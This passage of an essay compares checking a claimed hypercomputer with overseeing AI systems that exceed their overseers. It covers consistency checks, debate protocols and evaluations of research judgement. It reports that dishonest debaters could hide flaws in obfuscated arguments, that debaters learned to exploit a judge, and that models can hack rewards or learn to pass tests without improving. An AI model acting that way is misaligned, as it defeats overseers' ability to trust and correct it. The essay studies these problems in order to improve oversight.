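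Ketland (2000), in *physical computability*, set aside how to verify the theory and asked what would follow if we accepted it. Shipman answered that "this physical theory is correct" would serve as a new axiom alongside ZFC. If the device reported that the search for a contradiction in ZFC never halts, the observer would have a physical reason to believe that ZFC is consistent. The games for entangled devices also rest on a physical assumption.

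How much belief such an axiom deserves depends on what it covers. The relativistic device requires the theory to hold over endless time, but every experiment so far has covered a finite stretch. The requirement is open to doubt because physicists expect even the largest black holes to evaporate after about 10<sup>100</sup> years unless new matter keeps falling in. At a billion steps per second, a computer could complete about 3 × 10<sup>116</sup> steps in that time. The device would then be an ordinary computer with a very long running time, and the lack of a halt signal would not show that a program runs forever, since it could halt later.

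The observer also can't reduce this doubt by asking the device about more programs. Suppose that programs of some kind are equally likely to halt or not, that the observer is 90% sure the device works, and that a device that doesn't work is always silent. If the device is silent about one of these programs, the observer should be about 91% sure that the program never halts. Silence about a thousand other programs wouldn't make the observer any surer that the device works, because a mistake in the theory would produce the same silence every time.

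## Trusting AI systems that know more than their overseers

Nobody has built a hypercomputer, but people already rely on machines whose answers they often can't check. Some AI systems play chess better than any human or find proofs too long for a mathematician to read. The people who train, test and use these systems, here called overseers, face a problem much like that of the observer checking a claimed hypercomputer.

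The main difference between AI systems and a machine that solves the halting problem is that AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they exceed their overseers in speed and skill but not in what they can compute in principle. The overseer is therefore more like the practical observer, who has too little time, than the idealized one.

With enough time, an overseer could repeat an AI system's whole calculation by hand. But this would only show that the computer ran the program properly. If the system's reasoning was flawed, the hand calculation would contain the same flaw.

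### Answers with and without a witness

Some of an AI system's answers come with evidence that an overseer can check without knowing how the system found it, and others don't:

| Claim | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| This theorem is true | a formal proof that a proof checker accepts |
| This program has a flaw | an input on which it fails |
| This program has no flaw | a proof that it meets a full specification |
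| This model sometimes gives dangerous advice | a prompt that produces such advice |
| This model never gives dangerous advice | usually nothing short of trying every prompt |
| This event has a 30% chance of happening | no single outcome, but many forecasts can be scored later |
| This research plan is better than that one | nothing that everyone would accept |

Claiming that a program has a flaw is like answering "halts", because one failing input settles it, while claiming that it has no flaw is like answering "never halts", because the claim covers every input. A finite proof can sometimes cover all the cases, as with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For software, this requires a full specification of exactly what the program must do for each input.

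Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a collection of programming problems whose makers had added test cases to an older one, partly because wrong programs were passing the original tests.

A claim that a model will never do something is decidable in principle if the model's inputs have a maximum length. For example, a model that reads 1,000 symbols from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible inputs. The idealized observer could try them all, but for a real overseer this is as impractical as waiting for the six-state record machine to halt.

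### Checking a model's answers against each other

When overseers can't grade an answer, they can still look for contradictions, as the observer does by giving the device several rewritten copies of one machine. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tried this on Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. The program rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

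Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to a chess position without pawns or castling, so a chess program should give it the same rating. On 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Even a beginner can see that at least one of the two ratings must be wrong, though not which one. Letting the program examine eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

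Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast future events. Each check compared answers that should fit together under the rules of probability or common sense, such as the chances that an event will and won't happen. The table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

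| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated the contradictions it targeted, but results on the other two checks got slightly worse. It would have been more reassuring if fixing one kind of contradiction had also reduced the others, because an overseer can test only a limited number of rules.

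*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures a forecaster's contradictions by how much money a gambler could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will buy or sell tickets for 60 cents that pay $1 if the named party wins. A gambler who sells it one ticket on each party collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

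Their measure uses a market whose prices move as the gambler trades, which makes the profit smaller. If the forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the measure is about 0.01, the level at which a check counts as failed. For 0.89 and 0.01, it is about 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability matters more.

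OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed more than half the checks of whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1. Among the forecasters tested, those that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate. The correlation reached 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities but was weak or negative for some others.

But making a forecaster consistent doesn't make it right. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, but found that this didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on the other checks. They point out that a forecaster that gives 50% for every question passes several of the checks, much like a device that answers "never halts" to every question.

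### Consistency in newer models

The best models of 2026 contradict themselves much less. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. If it gives a report from that source a 90% chance of being true when the source is careful and a 50% chance when it isn't, it should give the report an overall chance of 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 78%. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

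The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Every question had a known right answer, so Potash could also test whether larger contradictions predict larger errors. They did in all seven models, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

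An overseer can also use contradictions to improve the answers. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 to answer groups of related questions. They trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on each group and revise the forecasts together. The revisions removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, by 9.3%.

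Two simpler methods removed all the inconsistency but were less effective at improving accuracy. Adjusting the forecasts to make them consistent, without considering the reasoning behind them, reduced the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a model without special training to reconcile them made the score 4% worse. Consistent forecasts can therefore be less accurate than inconsistent ones. Similarly, a device that follows a nonstandard model of arithmetic can pass every consistency check and still give false answers.

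### Debate with a limited judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their argument compares what a judge limited to polynomial time can settle under different conditions:

- Working alone, the judge can settle questions in P, the class that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
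- With one argument to read, the judge can settle questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short evidence that is easy to check.
- With two debaters who play perfectly over polynomially many rounds, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

Suppose the debaters disagree about how many primes have at most 100 digits. One splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and the other picks the half whose count it disputes. After about 333 such steps, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

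The judge's part is easy, but the honest debater has to know the correct counts for enormous ranges. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10<sup>50</sup> steps to count all the primes. Their theorem doesn't account for these steps because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest debater can always win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method resembles halving a disputed run between two rival devices, except that some steps may call for human judgement. It applies only to calculations the honest debater can carry out, so it wouldn't help with the primes.

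In later work, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge has to read, and finds that very few are enough even for complex tasks. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient protocols that use a single system and replace the opponent with random questions.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

A dishonest debater can still use an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose the debater claims that *N*, the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, is itself prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root of *N* into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of *N*. Exactly one of these claims is false, the one about the range that contains the smaller prime.

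A fast primality test shows the honest debater that *N* isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. But finding out which one is nearly as hard as factoring *N*. If the honest debater has to pick one claim to attack, it has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. (Here the judge could run the primality test too, but most questions have no such shortcut.)

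*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, has the honest debater estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than locate the flaw. The other debater can then gain only by showing that one of these estimates is too high or too low, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The guarantee requires the main conclusion to hold despite small errors in the estimates. The argument about *N* doesn't meet this condition, because it fails if even one of its million claims is false. Some correct arguments may depend on many steps that all have to be right, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that an honest debater could win with one.

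### What happens in real debates

These theorems assume a judge who follows the rules without mistakes. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but some of this benefit came from quoting the text rather than from better reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues had one AI model solve a programming or logic problem, another copy of it criticize the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right. The judge had all the relevant material. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100, compared with hearing only the solver defend its answer. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted also fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference.

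Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only five pairings. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. A good objection often gives the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

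*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions that are harder to check. Its experiments included 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three turns each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one.

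In the main experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It did not improve when a single system argued for one answer. Even after a debate, people chose the false statement more than two times in five, while guessing would be wrong half the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. Without any instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In discussions among similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one.

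Developers can also use the judge's verdict as a reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one debater proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and the first replies before the judge decides. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces it, compared with standard training on feedback from AI models. They also cite an experiment on mathematical problems in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

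When two rival devices disagree, the observer can settle the dispute with a calculation. Many AI debates instead depend on a judge, who may pick the weaker argument.

### Judging research without a witness

Overseers would like AI systems to help with AI safety research, including deciding which projects are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make such decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them. Four of them scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

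The researchers' first opinions were a poor standard for grading anyone. Baig and colleagues report that one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences that the first researcher held with strong confidence. Among the 92 pairs with a clear difference in score, estimated agreement was 77%.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). If all 19 models had tossed a coin for each pair, the best of them would have done this well about half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't just guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

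In a consistency check, showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed some models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger changes tended to score worse. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information for a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. These limits may explain some of the disagreement, but even without them, the test would count a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points for it. Only carrying out the proposed research could show who was right, and even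 then people might disagree about its value.

AI systems have done much better at safety research when they could measure their progress. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery, that already had public tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results show that a model deceives less often in tests, but they don't guarantee that it will never deceive.

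### Where the comparison misleads

The developers of an AI system can save a copy of it and start that copy afresh for every question, so the system can't use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. With a device left by extraterrestrials, the observer can only assume that it answers each question independently.

Overseers can also look inside a model to choose what to test. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. But when they used the model's internal weights to find the fact that most influenced its prediction and reworded that one, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

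Running a model several times helps separate random errors from persistent ones. In Potash's tests, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted themselves by the same amount on average. But GLM's contradictions mostly changed direction when the question was reworded, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist, so running it more times would only repeat them.

Developers can retrain a model if tests expose a fault, whereas the observer can only reject the device. But retraining can hide a fault, because the model may learn to pass the test without improving in other ways. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another AI system look for new contradictions during training, so that the model can't just learn to pass a fixed list of tests.

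Overseers also rarely need a system to be right in every possible case. A halting oracle must be right about every program, but a translation program can be useful with an error rate of one in a thousand. If the translation program makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen texts, the overseer can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar texts is below 0.1%.

This reasoning doesn't work if a single failure would be disastrous or if someone is looking for the system's weak points. Fluri and colleagues also searched for chess positions on which Leela would contradict itself, improving the most promising ones step by step. This search found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling did. An overseer who needs to know that a system will never fail, even when an attacker chooses the inputs, still needs a proof or other argument that covers every case.
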